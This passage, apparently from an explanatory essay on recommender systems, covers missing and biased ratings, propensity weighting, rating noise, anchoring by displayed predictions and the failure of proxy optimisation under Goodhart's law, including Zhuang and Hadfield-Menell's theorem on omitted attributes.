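Buyers may also leave no rating because they have nothing new to report. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) tracked eBay sellers for a year after their first listing in March 2011. Buyers were more likely to rate a seller's early sales than later ones, even when the same sellers were compared over time. The researchers think that people rate when they have learned something about the seller, and that they learn little from a good experience with an established one. Their best evidence comes from negative ratings that buyers left by mistake and later removed. After such a rating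 appeared, the next buyers were more likely to leave a rating, and more likely to leave a negative one. A platform that treats every unrated sale as a warning would therefore be unfair to established sellers, unless it compares them with others at the same stage.

Ratings can still be informative when many are missing. Hui and colleagues fitted a model to the eBay data and estimated that after 25 sales and about 17 ratings, a buyer could tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy. If buyers shared bad experiences more readily, they would learn almost as fast as if everyone had to rate. However, the model has only two types of seller, and some of its inputs come from a survey in which shoppers guessed how often each type provides a good experience. A recommender's job is also closer to deciding which of a hundred decent films one person would like best, and that is much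 harder than sorting sellers into good and bad.

### Training with weights

The weighting that recovered 2.9 for the song also works for training a recommender. Let $P_{ui}$ be the probability that person $u$'s rating of item $i$ appears in the log, which statisticians call its propensity. Schnabel and colleagues keep the usual matrix factorisation model and divide each squared error by the propensity:

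$$\sum_{\text{known } (u,i)} \frac{(R_{ui}-\hat{r}_{ui})^2}{P_{ui}} + \text{penalty on large parameter values}$$

*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives a short proof that weighting each error by $1/P_{ui}$ removes the bias. Each error enters the sum with probability $P_{ui}$ and counts $1/P_{ui}$ times when it does, so on average it counts exactly once. The weighted sum therefore estimates the error over the whole table, including the empty cells. The same weights also correct the bias in testing. In the case with the false 5s, the weighted average errors are 0.102 and 0.026 stars, which are the true values.

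The method requires every propensity to be above zero and either known or well estimated. A platform knows the propensities if it decides at random what to show and everyone responds. When people choose for themselves, the platform has to estimate the propensities, and Schnabel and colleagues do this in two ways.

The first takes a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items and applies Bayes' rule:

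$$P(\text{rated} \mid \text{rating is } r) = \frac{P(\text{rating is } r \mid \text{rated}) \times P(\text{rated})}{P(\text{rating is } r)}$$

In the song example, 3.3% of listeners rated the song, and 20 of the 33 ratings (60.6%) are 5s. If a random sample shows that 20% of all listeners would give it a 5, the propensity for a 5 is 0.606 × 0.033 / 0.2, or 10%, which is correct.

The second method predicts who rates what from known facts, such as a shopper's age or whether the shop promoted the item, without using a random sample. It assumes that, given those facts, a person's opinion of an item doesn't affect whether they rate it. This assumption leaves out much of the problem for a platform worried that people rate what they love.

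Schnabel and colleagues tried the first method on the Yahoo! songs, setting aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities. On the remaining random ratings, weighting cut the RMSE from 1.38 stars to 0.99. They tried the second method in a simulated online shop, where 290 paid participants looked for a coat to buy and then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. Weighting cut the RMSE only from 1.10 to 1.05. The second method is weaker, which might explain the smaller gain, but the coat shoppers may instead have been less selective than the radio listeners.

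Rough propensities can be better than none. Suppose the music service estimates that listeners who would give a 2 have a 4% chance of rating, when the true chance is 2%. The ten 2s then stand for 250 people rather than 500, and the weighted mean is 3.2, which is still too high but much closer to the true mean of 2.9 than the unweighted 3.9 is. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, training with badly estimated propensities still worked better than ordinary training. The simulations favored the method, though, because the chance of rating depended only on the star value, as the estimation method assumes.

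Weighting also makes estimates less stable. Each 3 in the song's log counts ten times as much as each 5, so a few 3s given carelessly could distort the estimate considerably. A platform can limit this by overstating the smallest propensities, but some of the bias then remains.

The weights correct for missing ratings but not for misreported ones, so they leave the rest of the gap between $R$ and $U$ unchanged. If every listener who thought the song was worth 2 would post a 3 instead, correct weights would give a mean of 3.4. That is the average all 1,000 people would have posted, but it is still half a star above the average of what they thought the song was worth.

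### How well the assumption holds

The requirement that every propensity be above zero looks doubtful for some people. In the LaunchCast survey, 6.8% of participants said that they never rate songs they hate. Weighting cannot recover their opinions of those songs, so other people's low ratings have to stand in for them, which works only if the two groups dislike the same songs.

People's propensity to leave a review may also change from day to day. In *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025) find that weekend reviews are more negative, mainly because different people choose to review then. A propensity estimate that ignores timing would miss this difference between weekend and weekday reviewers.

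Even when weighting reduces prediction error, it may not improve the list a person sees. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) simulated ratings with different amounts of bias towards liked items. Weighting lowered the error at every level of bias, but when the bias was weak, plain matrix factorisation ranked items better. A platform that only needs to rank films could therefore make its recommendations worse by correcting a mild bias.

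Recent work has not settled how much these problems matter in practice. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Archimbaud and colleagues still describe the effect of non-random gaps in the ratings on models of this kind as "not well understood", apart from a few studies. In *Online Reviews*, a survey of the research, Rossi and Bondi (2026) conclude that many distortions in reviews are hard to address without introducing new trade-offs.

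The best check on the propensities is a fresh random sample, which can be small. The 5% that Schnabel and colleagues set aside was only about 2,700 ratings. But only the items in such a sample are chosen at random. The LaunchCast participants had all clicked a link to join a study, and most MovieLens members never answered the site's questions about unseen films. People who ignore such requests are therefore missing from both the log and the correction.

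## How steady is a rating, and how much does the screen change it?

Even if a platform persuaded every member to rate every film, many of the ratings would change if it asked again a month later. Some people would have been torn between two scores the first time, and others would now see a different number beside the empty stars.

### Asking twice

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate the same films more than once and compared each person's answers. Differences in taste can't explain the disagreements, because the person and the film are the same each time. The RMSE between two sets of answers ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars.

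People can disagree with themselves this much without being careless. Suppose Ana thinks a film is worth about 3.5 stars, but the site accepts only whole stars. She is equally likely to give it 3 or 4 on any given day. Two of her ratings will match half the time and differ by one star the other half, which gives an RMSE of 0.71.

MovieLens members were about as consistent in a test by Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* When they rated a film again, they gave it the same score about 60% of the time, according to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). If the other 40% of ratings had all moved by exactly one star, the RMSE would have been 0.63.

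### The lowest error a predictor can reach

Noise of this kind limits how well any system can predict ratings. Write each rating as a stable part $T$ plus an error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from one occasion to the next. Then for any prediction $P$ made in advance,

$$E[(R-P)^2] = E[(T-P)^2] + \sigma^2 \ge \sigma^2$$

Even a perfect predictor, with $P = T$, is typically off by $\sigma$, because nobody can predict whether Ana's rating on a given day will be above or below $T$. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* calls this minimum error the magic barrier.

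Dividing the RMSE between the two sets of ratings in a re-rating study by $\sqrt{2}$ gives an estimate of the barrier, because the difference between two ratings has twice the variance of the noise in one. Amatriain and colleagues found RMSEs of 0.56 to 0.82 stars, which imply a barrier of roughly 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

These figures can be compared only roughly with the 0.8567 that won the Netflix Prize, because they come from different people rating different films. On that comparison, noise would make up between 21% and 45% of the winner's squared error, so better predictions would still be possible. However, volunteers who remember their first answers look steadier than they are, while Netflix members rated films over several years and some may have shared an account. If people are steadier about films they love than about films they find middling, a sample with more middling films will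 also have a higher barrier. A platform that wants to know its own barrier should therefore ask its own members. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* reports a study of this type among users of a commercial film recommendation site.

Distortions that people repeat, such as the star Ben adds for his friends, are part of $T$, so a system could reach the barrier without predicting private utility.

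Asking people to rate items again can also reduce the noise in their ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) did this and reported very significant improvements in accuracy. Averaging two ratings would cut noise of 0.5 stars to about 0.35. The researchers concede that nobody will re-rate everything, so they also studied how much a system gains when people re-rate only some items. Re-rating a film takes a member about as much effort as rating a new one, and a platform short of ratings might prefer to ask for the new one.

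### Showing people a number first

Cosley and colleagues also tested whether a displayed prediction changes the rating. MovieLens members re-rated films beside a "predicted" score based on their own earlier rating, which the researchers left unchanged, raised by one star or lowered by one star. Members tended to give higher ratings beside raised scores and lower ratings beside lowered ones, though Sami's summary doesn't give the size of the shift. This tendency to move toward a number seen beforehand is called anchoring.

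Members were also more consistent when the displayed score was accurate, but their second rating was then partly a copy of the first. A platform that measured noise while showing predictions would overestimate how well its members know their own preferences.

Members had seen these films some time before, so they may have relied on the prediction because they had half forgotten them. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) ruled out that explanation by having people rate something they had just watched. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom in a laboratory. Most of them were shown one of two ratings, 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, presented as a recommender system's prediction of their own rating. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random.

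| When viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after a 4.5 | Average rating after a 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average.

The first two rows help show whether a predicted rating changes how much people enjoy an episode or only the rating they report. A prediction shown after the episode can't have made it any funnier, yet it moved ratings nearly as much as one shown before. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring happens when people are deciding on an answer, which is probably right for much of the effect. But each group had only about 30 people, and the margin of error on the difference between 0.70 and 0.55 is about ±0.65 stars. Expectations could have changed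 people's enjoyment by a few tenths of a star without this experiment detecting it.

The third row suggests that people treat a prediction as evidence and discount it when the source seems unreliable, but the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 is small enough to be chance. Adomavicius and colleagues infer the discounting because the 0.70 was statistically significant and the 0.25 was not.

### How large is the pull?

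The other two experiments used a working recommender, trained on ratings that people had given before seeing any predictions. In the second, the researchers showed 197 people the real prediction for a show they had not seen, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction, and each person then watched the show. In the third, 61 people rated 50 jokes without predictions, then 40 more beside predictions that the researchers had left alone or changed by up to 1.5 stars.

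| Experiment | Gap between high and low predictions | Gap between resulting ratings | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom episode, invented predictions shown beforehand | 3 stars | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Television shows, altered predictions | 3 stars | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 3 stars | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The journal version of this work, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), covers the same three experiments. A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), puts the shift at about 0.35 stars per star and reports the effect for films, television, songs and jokes. The direction seems robust, but the size is less certain, because 0.35 matches the joke experiment while the two television experiments suggest a figure closer to 0.2. People may rely on the displayed numbers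 more when rating forty jokes in a row than when rating a show after a whole episode.

Either figure is large enough to matter for collaborative filtering. If Ana sees a prediction of 4.5 for a film and Ben sees 2.5, they could enjoy it equally and still rate it 0.3 to 0.7 stars apart. People also differ in how much the prediction they see affects their rating. The correlation between the alteration and the resulting rating averaged 0.37 across the joke raters but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 for individuals, so a system can't subtract the same correction from everyone's ratings.

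Displayed predictions could also make a recommender look more accurate than it is by pulling people's ratings towards them, but the evidence for this is thin. Calculated from the averages and spreads in the 2011 paper, the recommender's RMSE on jokes was about 0.99 stars with unaltered predictions and 1.07 without predictions, though the jokes without predictions were always shown last. For television shows, the figures were 0.97 with predictions and 0.95 without. Large, deliberate errors in the predictions clearly moved people's ratings, but unaltered predictions barely changed the recommender's measured accuracy.

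One objection to all these experiments is that nothing was at stake, so a participant who didn't care about the answer may have typed something near the number on the screen. The 2022 review describes an experiment that addresses this, in which people named their own price, up to 99 cents, for songs they could actually buy. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. This shows that the effect isn't confined to answers with nothing at stake or to numbers on the same scale. It is weaker evidence that people are making a mistake, though, because a buyer who has heard a sample may reasonably think the prediction is a guide to how much they will like the song after twenty plays.

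### Averages, stars and lists without numbers

Many sites display an average of other people's ratings instead of a personal prediction. In another experiment in the review, which also used jokes, the two had effects of similar size. When people saw both, the effects were not additive, and the personal prediction seemed to have more influence. This is perhaps unsurprising, since only the prediction is presented as being about the person reading it.

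Changing how a prediction is displayed helps a little. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested seven ways of displaying one. None removed the bias, but graphical displays produced less of it than equivalent numbers when people answered on a numerical scale. This seems to be partly because a predicted rating from 1 to 5 is easy to copy when people answer on the same scale.

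Removing the scores worked better. When the researchers showed people a list of top recommendations without scores, they found no discernible bias in later ratings. When the list included scores, the usual bias returned. This comparison differs slightly from the earlier ones. Because it makes little sense to show people a list of the system's worst recommendations, the researchers compared lists labelled as top picks with the same kind of list without the label. Still, the result suggests that a platform can recommend a film without distorting its rating much, provided it doesn't show a score.

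In most of this research, people gave their ratings within minutes of seeing the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little work has tested whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month. A member who picks a film on Sunday because of a predicted 4.5 and rates it on Friday may have forgotten the number, unless the site shows it again on the rating page.

### One random vote

A displayed score can also affect later scores. If a comment with many upvotes gets even more, it may be a good comment, or readers may be following earlier readers. It's hard to tell which from ordinary data. For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore added votes at random to comments on a news site where readers can vote them up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, and the researchers can't name the site for legal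 reasons.

A single false upvote made positive votes 32% more likely. If five in a hundred readers would normally have upvoted a comment, between six and seven would now do so. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) reports that the positive bias persisted over the five months. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

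Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends on which votes happened to come first. Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores because an enthusiastic reader saw one of them in its first few minutes. The 25% is a difference in scores and doesn't mean that anyone enjoyed the comments 25% more. The display could raise a score by improving readers' opinions of a comment, or by getting more of its admirers to vote, which would change whose opinions are missing.

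People correct downvotes, but they don't seem to do the same with star ratings. In the sitcom experiment, the low prediction lowered ratings by 0.44 stars, while the high one raised them by only 0.26. This may be because a reader who sees an unfair downvote on a decent comment can correct it with one click, while the sitcom viewers saw a prediction of their own taste and had nobody to defend.

A film site also can't assume the 25% figure applies to its ratings. Voting on a comment takes a second, and the voter can see the comment's current score. Someone rating a film has spent two hours watching it and may have firmer views.

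### What a star means to each person

Two people who value a film equally may also give it different scores because they use the scale differently. The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average from their ratings, so that a 4 from someone who averages 4.5 counts as mildly negative. Suppose four people each rate three films on a site that allows half stars, and one of them, Dev, rates different films from the other people.

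| Rater | Worth to them | Stars given | After subtracting own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Chloe | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3.5, 4 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |
| Dev | 4, 4.5, 5 | 4, 4.5, 5 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |

Subtraction corrects Ben's generosity completely. It doesn't help with Chloe, who avoids the ends of the scale, so her opinions still look half as strong as Ana's. Dividing by the spread of each person's ratings would fix that and give all four people the same numbers. But those numbers would be wrong for Dev, who used the scale just as Ana did and chose better films. His least favourite was worth as much to him as Ana's favourite was to her, but it would count as a bad film.

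Chloe and Dev look the same in the last column, and no arithmetic on their own ratings can reliably tell them apart. Other people's ratings of the same films can help. Matrix factorisation uses those ratings by fitting the user term $b_u$ together with the item term $b_i$, so its user term works better than plain subtraction. If everyone who saw Dev's films liked them, the fit can attribute his high ratings to the films, but if the films suit only Dev, it may still attribute them to generous rating.

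Averages based on few ratings are also unreliable. If a person's ratings typically vary by one star, an average of five of them is off by about 0.45 stars, and subtracting that average from the person's ratings adds the same error to every score.

Sami reports that Cosley and colleagues found that a scale with more stars gave slightly better predictions, and that people's answers leaned positive when the only options were like and dislike. Someone who found a film watchable has to choose one of the two, and apparently many choose like.

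The order of the questions on a review form can make a person's ratings more or less extreme. In three experiments and a large set of existing data, Zhou and Liu (2026) compared forms that ask for the star rating first with forms that ask for the written review first. Giving the stars first raised the ratings of good services and lowered the ratings of bad ones. They attribute this to quick emotional reactions and to how much thought people put in, and they find a stronger effect for products that people buy for pleasure. If a person rates a mixture of good and bad items, the two shifts could cancel out in their average, so subtracting that average would not correct the ratings. It isn't obvious which order brings ratings closer to private utility. People may exaggerate in their first reaction, or they may talk themselves out of what they felt as they write the review.

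### When the question changes the enjoyment

So far the screen has mostly changed what people report, but being asked for ratings can also change the experience itself. In *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a test of this by Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in September 2026. They ran eight studies and eight supplemental replications with 16,311 participants in total, using activities that included games, food, songs, videos and artwork.

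People who rated an experience repeatedly paid more attention to small changes in it. Their enjoyment fell faster when the experience was getting less appealing, and rating could also make an improvement more noticeable. Hong and O'Brien report that annoyance at the constant questions did not explain the results in most of their tests of that possibility. Annoyance also would not easily explain why people noticed improvements more.

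In the notation used earlier, this is a change in $U$, not in the gap. Suppose a streaming service asks Ana to rate every episode of a series that slowly gets worse. By the sixth episode, her honest rating is a 2. If she hadn't been asked to rate the episodes, she might have enjoyed it enough to give it about a 3. Her rating is accurate for her but too low for members who aren't asked to rate every episode.

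This complicates measuring enjoyment. Psychologists who want to avoid the distortions of memory ask people how they feel as they go along, as Wirtz and colleagues did seven times a day with students on holiday. If frequent questions make people more aware of ups and downs, those reports describe a slightly different holiday from the one the students would otherwise have had. Re-rating studies have a similar problem, because they assume that giving the first score doesn't affect the second.

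Nordqvist gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and Hong and O'Brien call for longer studies in more realistic settings. Most film recommenders prompt for one rating per film, after it ends. This is less of a concern than prompting after every episode or every stage of a service.

### Which errors average out?

With enough raters, averaging a film's ratings cancels their independent errors but not the errors they share. The table shows the typical error in that average, assuming each rating has noise of 0.5 stars and a displayed number pulls ratings by 0.17 to 0.35 stars per star.

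| Source of error | 10 raters | 100 raters | 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each rating | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Personal predictions half a star too high or too low, at random | 0.03–0.06 | 0.01–0.02 | Under 0.01 |
| A displayed average half a star too high | 0.09–0.18 | 0.09–0.18 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Raters who all mark half a star too generously | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noise is the largest of the three smaller errors when a film has only a few ratings, and it almost disappears for a popular one. A misleading average on the screen distorts ratings as much with ten thousand raters as with ten, because everybody sees it. Generous and harsh raters cancel out if they are spread evenly across films, but not if one type of film attracts the generous ones. The early upvote on the news site doesn't average out either, since every later reader sees a total that includes its effects.

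Having many other raters helps less with Ana's personal predictions. She rates each film once, so the noise in her ratings has to average out across the films in her own history, and anything that shifts her ratings of similar films in the same direction will look like taste. Displayed predictions can cause such a shift. If the system overestimates how much she likes documentaries, the prediction it shows her for every documentary she rates is too high, and her ratings move towards those predictions before the system retrains on them.

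## What goes wrong when a platform picks whatever has the highest predicted rating?

Sorting by predicted rating favours films whose ratings are predicted too high. A film can reach the top of Ana's list because she would like it or because the system overestimates how much she would like it. She sees only the top of the list, so these overestimates affect her even if the system's errors cancel out across the whole catalogue.

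The predicted rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the one that matters. Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about proxies. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its examples include wind speeds and school tests, but all four can occur with ratings.

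| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores tend to include lucky errors | Ana would like two films equally, and the one with the luckier prediction goes first |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Films get better as their averages rise from 3 to 4.5, but the films at 4.9 are concert recordings that only the band's fans have rated |
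| Causal | Changing the score doesn't change what it used to indicate | A site displays higher predictions, which pull ratings up, and nobody enjoys the films more |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | A distributor buys five-star reviews |

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind the simplest and most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the easiest to calculate.

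### The best of a hundred films

Suppose Ana hasn't seen any of 100 films. Their private utility to her follows a standard normal distribution, so the average film is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The system's prediction $P$ for each film adds an independent error:

$$P = U + e, \qquad U \sim N(0,1), \quad e \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.75. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so Ana would get an average utility of about 2.5 if the platform could measure utility directly. The predictions are more spread out than the utilities, with a variance of 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the highest of the 100 predictions averages 1.25 × 2.5, or about 3.1.

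Of the variance in the predictions, 64% comes from utility and 36% from error. For normal distributions, the expected utility of a film given its prediction is therefore

$$E[U \mid P] = \frac{P}{1+\sigma^2} = 0.64\,P$$

and the film at the top is worth about 2.0 on average.

To get the general result, let $m$ be the expected value of the best of $n$ standard normal draws. The highest prediction averages $m\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Dividing by $1+\sigma^2$ gives the utility Ana receives:

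$$\frac{m\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

So she gets $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ of the best available, no matter how long the list is. That fraction is 80% when $\sigma$ is 0.75, 71% when $\sigma$ is 1, and 45% when $\sigma$ is 2.

| Films to choose from | Highest prediction | Utility of the film picked | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
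| 10,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The disappointment grows with the catalogue, from 0.7 with ten films to 1.7 with ten thousand. But the film Ana gets also improves, from 1.2 to 3.1. With this kind of error, picking the highest prediction from a larger catalogue never makes her worse off.

A defender of the platform can also argue that the film with the highest prediction is still the best choice based on the predictions alone, because expected utility rises with the prediction. Ana misses out on the other 0.5 because the system has too little information about her. The platform can also correct the inflated prediction by multiplying every prediction by 0.64, which is called shrinkage. The order stays the same, but the top film's prediction becomes 2.0, so Ana gets what she was led to expect. A model trained to minimise squared error already does much of this for ratings.

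This defence is right when every prediction is equally noisy, but the raw order can be wrong when the noise differs, so the platform has to shrink the predictions before sorting them. Suppose a little-known film has a prediction of 2.4 with an error of 1, and a popular film has a prediction of 2.0 with an error of 0.5. Shrinkage divides the first by 2 and the second by 1.25, giving 1.2 and 1.6, so the popular film should go first.

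The defence also relies on extreme errors being rare. Suppose each film, regardless of quality, has a 1% chance of a data fault that adds 10 to its prediction. A list of 100 films then has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty film, which takes first place. The average utility of the top film drops from 2.0 to about 0.9. In this catalogue a prediction of 10 is a sign of a fault, so this is an example of the extremal kind of failure.

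### Errors that change the order

More ratings reduce random error, but not a misreport that Ana repeats. Whether such a misreport does any harm depends on how it differs from film to film. If she rates everything 0.8 stars above what it is worth to her, her list stays in the right order. Now suppose her gap depends on the film:

| | Private utility | Public rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3.2 | 4.6 | +1.4 |
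| Comedy | 3.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

A system that predicts both ratings perfectly puts the documentary first, and Ana gets a film worth 0.7 stars less to her than the comedy. Her average gap is only 0.6 stars, smaller than the harmless 0.8. The difference between any two ratings is

$$R_a - R_b = (U_a - U_b) + (\text{gap}_a - \text{gap}_b)$$

so the order reverses when the gaps favour the worse film by more than the utilities favour the better one. Here the gaps favour the documentary by 1.6 and the utilities favour the comedy by 0.7. Anything the two gaps have in common cancels out. The harm therefore depends much more on how the gap varies between items for one person than on how large it is on average.

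The effect on a whole list follows from the earlier calculation. If utilities and gaps are normally distributed, the share of the best available utility that Ana receives equals the correlation, across films, between her predicted ratings and her private utility. The figures in the table are for a system that predicts her ratings perfectly and, where her gap varies, a gap with a standard deviation of 0.75.

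| Ana's gap across films | Share of the best available utility she gets |
|---|---|
| The same for every film, whatever its size | 100% |
| Varies, and tends to be higher for films she values more (correlation 0.5) | 90% |
| Varies, unrelated to how much she values the film | 80% |
| Varies, and tends to be higher for films she values less (correlation −0.5) | 69% |

A viewer who rates films she didn't enjoy too kindly does more damage to her recommendations than one who exaggerates her enthusiasm for favourites. The exaggeration does little damage because her favourites belong at the top anyway.

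A gap that affects only one type of film can also fill the top of the list with that type. Suppose 20 of the 100 films are documentaries, which Ana values the same as other films on average, but her ratings add 1.4 standard deviations to documentaries only. A documentary then comes first 89% of the time, compared with 20% if the list followed what she values. The average gap over the catalogue is just 0.28. The top film is worth 2.05 on average, compared with 2.5 for the best film available, so Ana would probably still think her recommendations were good but wonder why so many were documentaries.

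The average gap matters whenever somebody compares a prediction with something outside the list, but not when the platform only orders the list. For example, if Ana watches a film only when its predicted rating is at least 4, an extra 0.8 stars on every film will sometimes lead her to watch one when she would rather have read a book.

The sources of error described in earlier sections (audiences, missing ratings and numbers on the screen) can all differ between types of item. Shrinkage can't remove the part of the gap between ratings and private utility that varies by type, unless the platform has other evidence of private utility to compare with the ratings.

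### When a rating leaves something out

So far each film's utility has been a single number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes, where a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point a system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system pursues a proxy that includes only some of the $L$ attributes and increases with each one it includes.

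One of their examples is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and quality of engagement. Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

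| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Maximising predicted ratings helps at first but eventually leaves the platform worse off than when it started. When the error was pure noise, by contrast, more selection always helped.

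Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a better score.

That outcome may be harmless if the omitted attributes matter very little, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach this level is compact. Loosely, going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, maximising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Diminishing returns to each attribute guarantee compactness, given some technical assumptions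 about how utilities and costs add up.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 critique by the philosopher Sven Neth, argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to show that a given proxy will do any harm. Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, both at least zero. Utility is $x + y$, and the possible states are those where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Optimizing a proxy that includes only $x$ leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

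Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. A boring film can ruin only one evening, but a recommender can do badly even if that is its worst mistake.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only when both features start at 3.

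Actual Balance already contains much of the conclusion it is supposed to prove. Once someone accepts that losing all of an omitted feature would be worse than the status quo, the conclusion follows from the theorem about omitted features. But people running a platform can think about whether the condition holds without knowing the mathematics. For example, most people could say whether Ana's homepage would be worse than it is today if it offered nothing relaxing.

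How far this applies to ratings depends on whether they omit something completely or only underweight it. In Neth's example, a proxy of $x + 0.5y$ gives $y$ half the weight it should have, but still leads to a state worth 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. With a weight of 0.1, the result is 5.05. Most people's ratings probably reflect to some extent how relaxing a film was, so the theorem's worst case is unlikely. A recommender also chooses from existing films. The top-rated film may happen to be relaxing, and the system can't make it less relaxing to gain another tenth of a star.

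Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the proxy can keep utility rising, provided each revision includes the right attributes and the system doesn't change too much between revisions. Neth objects that choosing the right attributes requires measuring all of them, and the platform uses a proxy because it can't do that. A simpler strategy is to stop optimizing when utility starts to fall. The platform then only needs to know whether utility is rising or falling, but even that is hard to tell when the effects are slow or something else is changing at the same time.

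### People with unusual tastes

Always showing the item with the highest expected score can also prevent a platform from finding out what someone would love. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) analyse this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, using a model where the proxy is not a rating but engagement, meaning whether a person picks anything from the list.

On each visit, the platform shows two items, and the person picks one or leaves. In the main example, popular items are worth 1 to everyone, and leaving is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but so much to a small fraction $p$ that their average value is 0. Each value also varies randomly from visit to visit. The platform doesn't know who the niche fans are and can find out only by showing people niche items and watching what they choose.

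With two popular items on the screen, people pick something 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item reduces that to 76% for people who aren't fans of it. When fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by always showing everybody only popular items, so the fans never see the niche items they would have loved.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that first shows everyone one item of each type. It keeps showing this mixture to people whose choices suggest they might be fans and switches everyone else to popular items. It switches most people after a visit or two, so a platform that expects them to keep coming back loses very little engagement. If each future visit counts 99% as much as the one before, the policy gives up 0.12% of engagement and raises average utility by 53.4%. If only the current visit counts, it gives up 10.6% of engagement and raises average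 utility by 29.3%.

The 53.4% depends heavily on an assumption about fans. To keep the average value of niche items at zero, the model gives fans a value of $(1-p)/p$. A niche item is therefore worth 99 to each fan if 1% of people are fans, and 999 if 0.1% are, compared with 1 for a popular item. Because each fan gains more when fans are rarer, the average gain stays large. If 1% of people valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, finding them all would raise average utility by less than 2%.

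The more general finding, that a patient platform loses almost no engagement by exploring a little, depends less on this assumption. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which fans' enthusiasm varied more gradually and the platform knew nothing about the distribution of tastes. Engagement and utility conflicted when few enough people were strongly enthusiastic about niche items.

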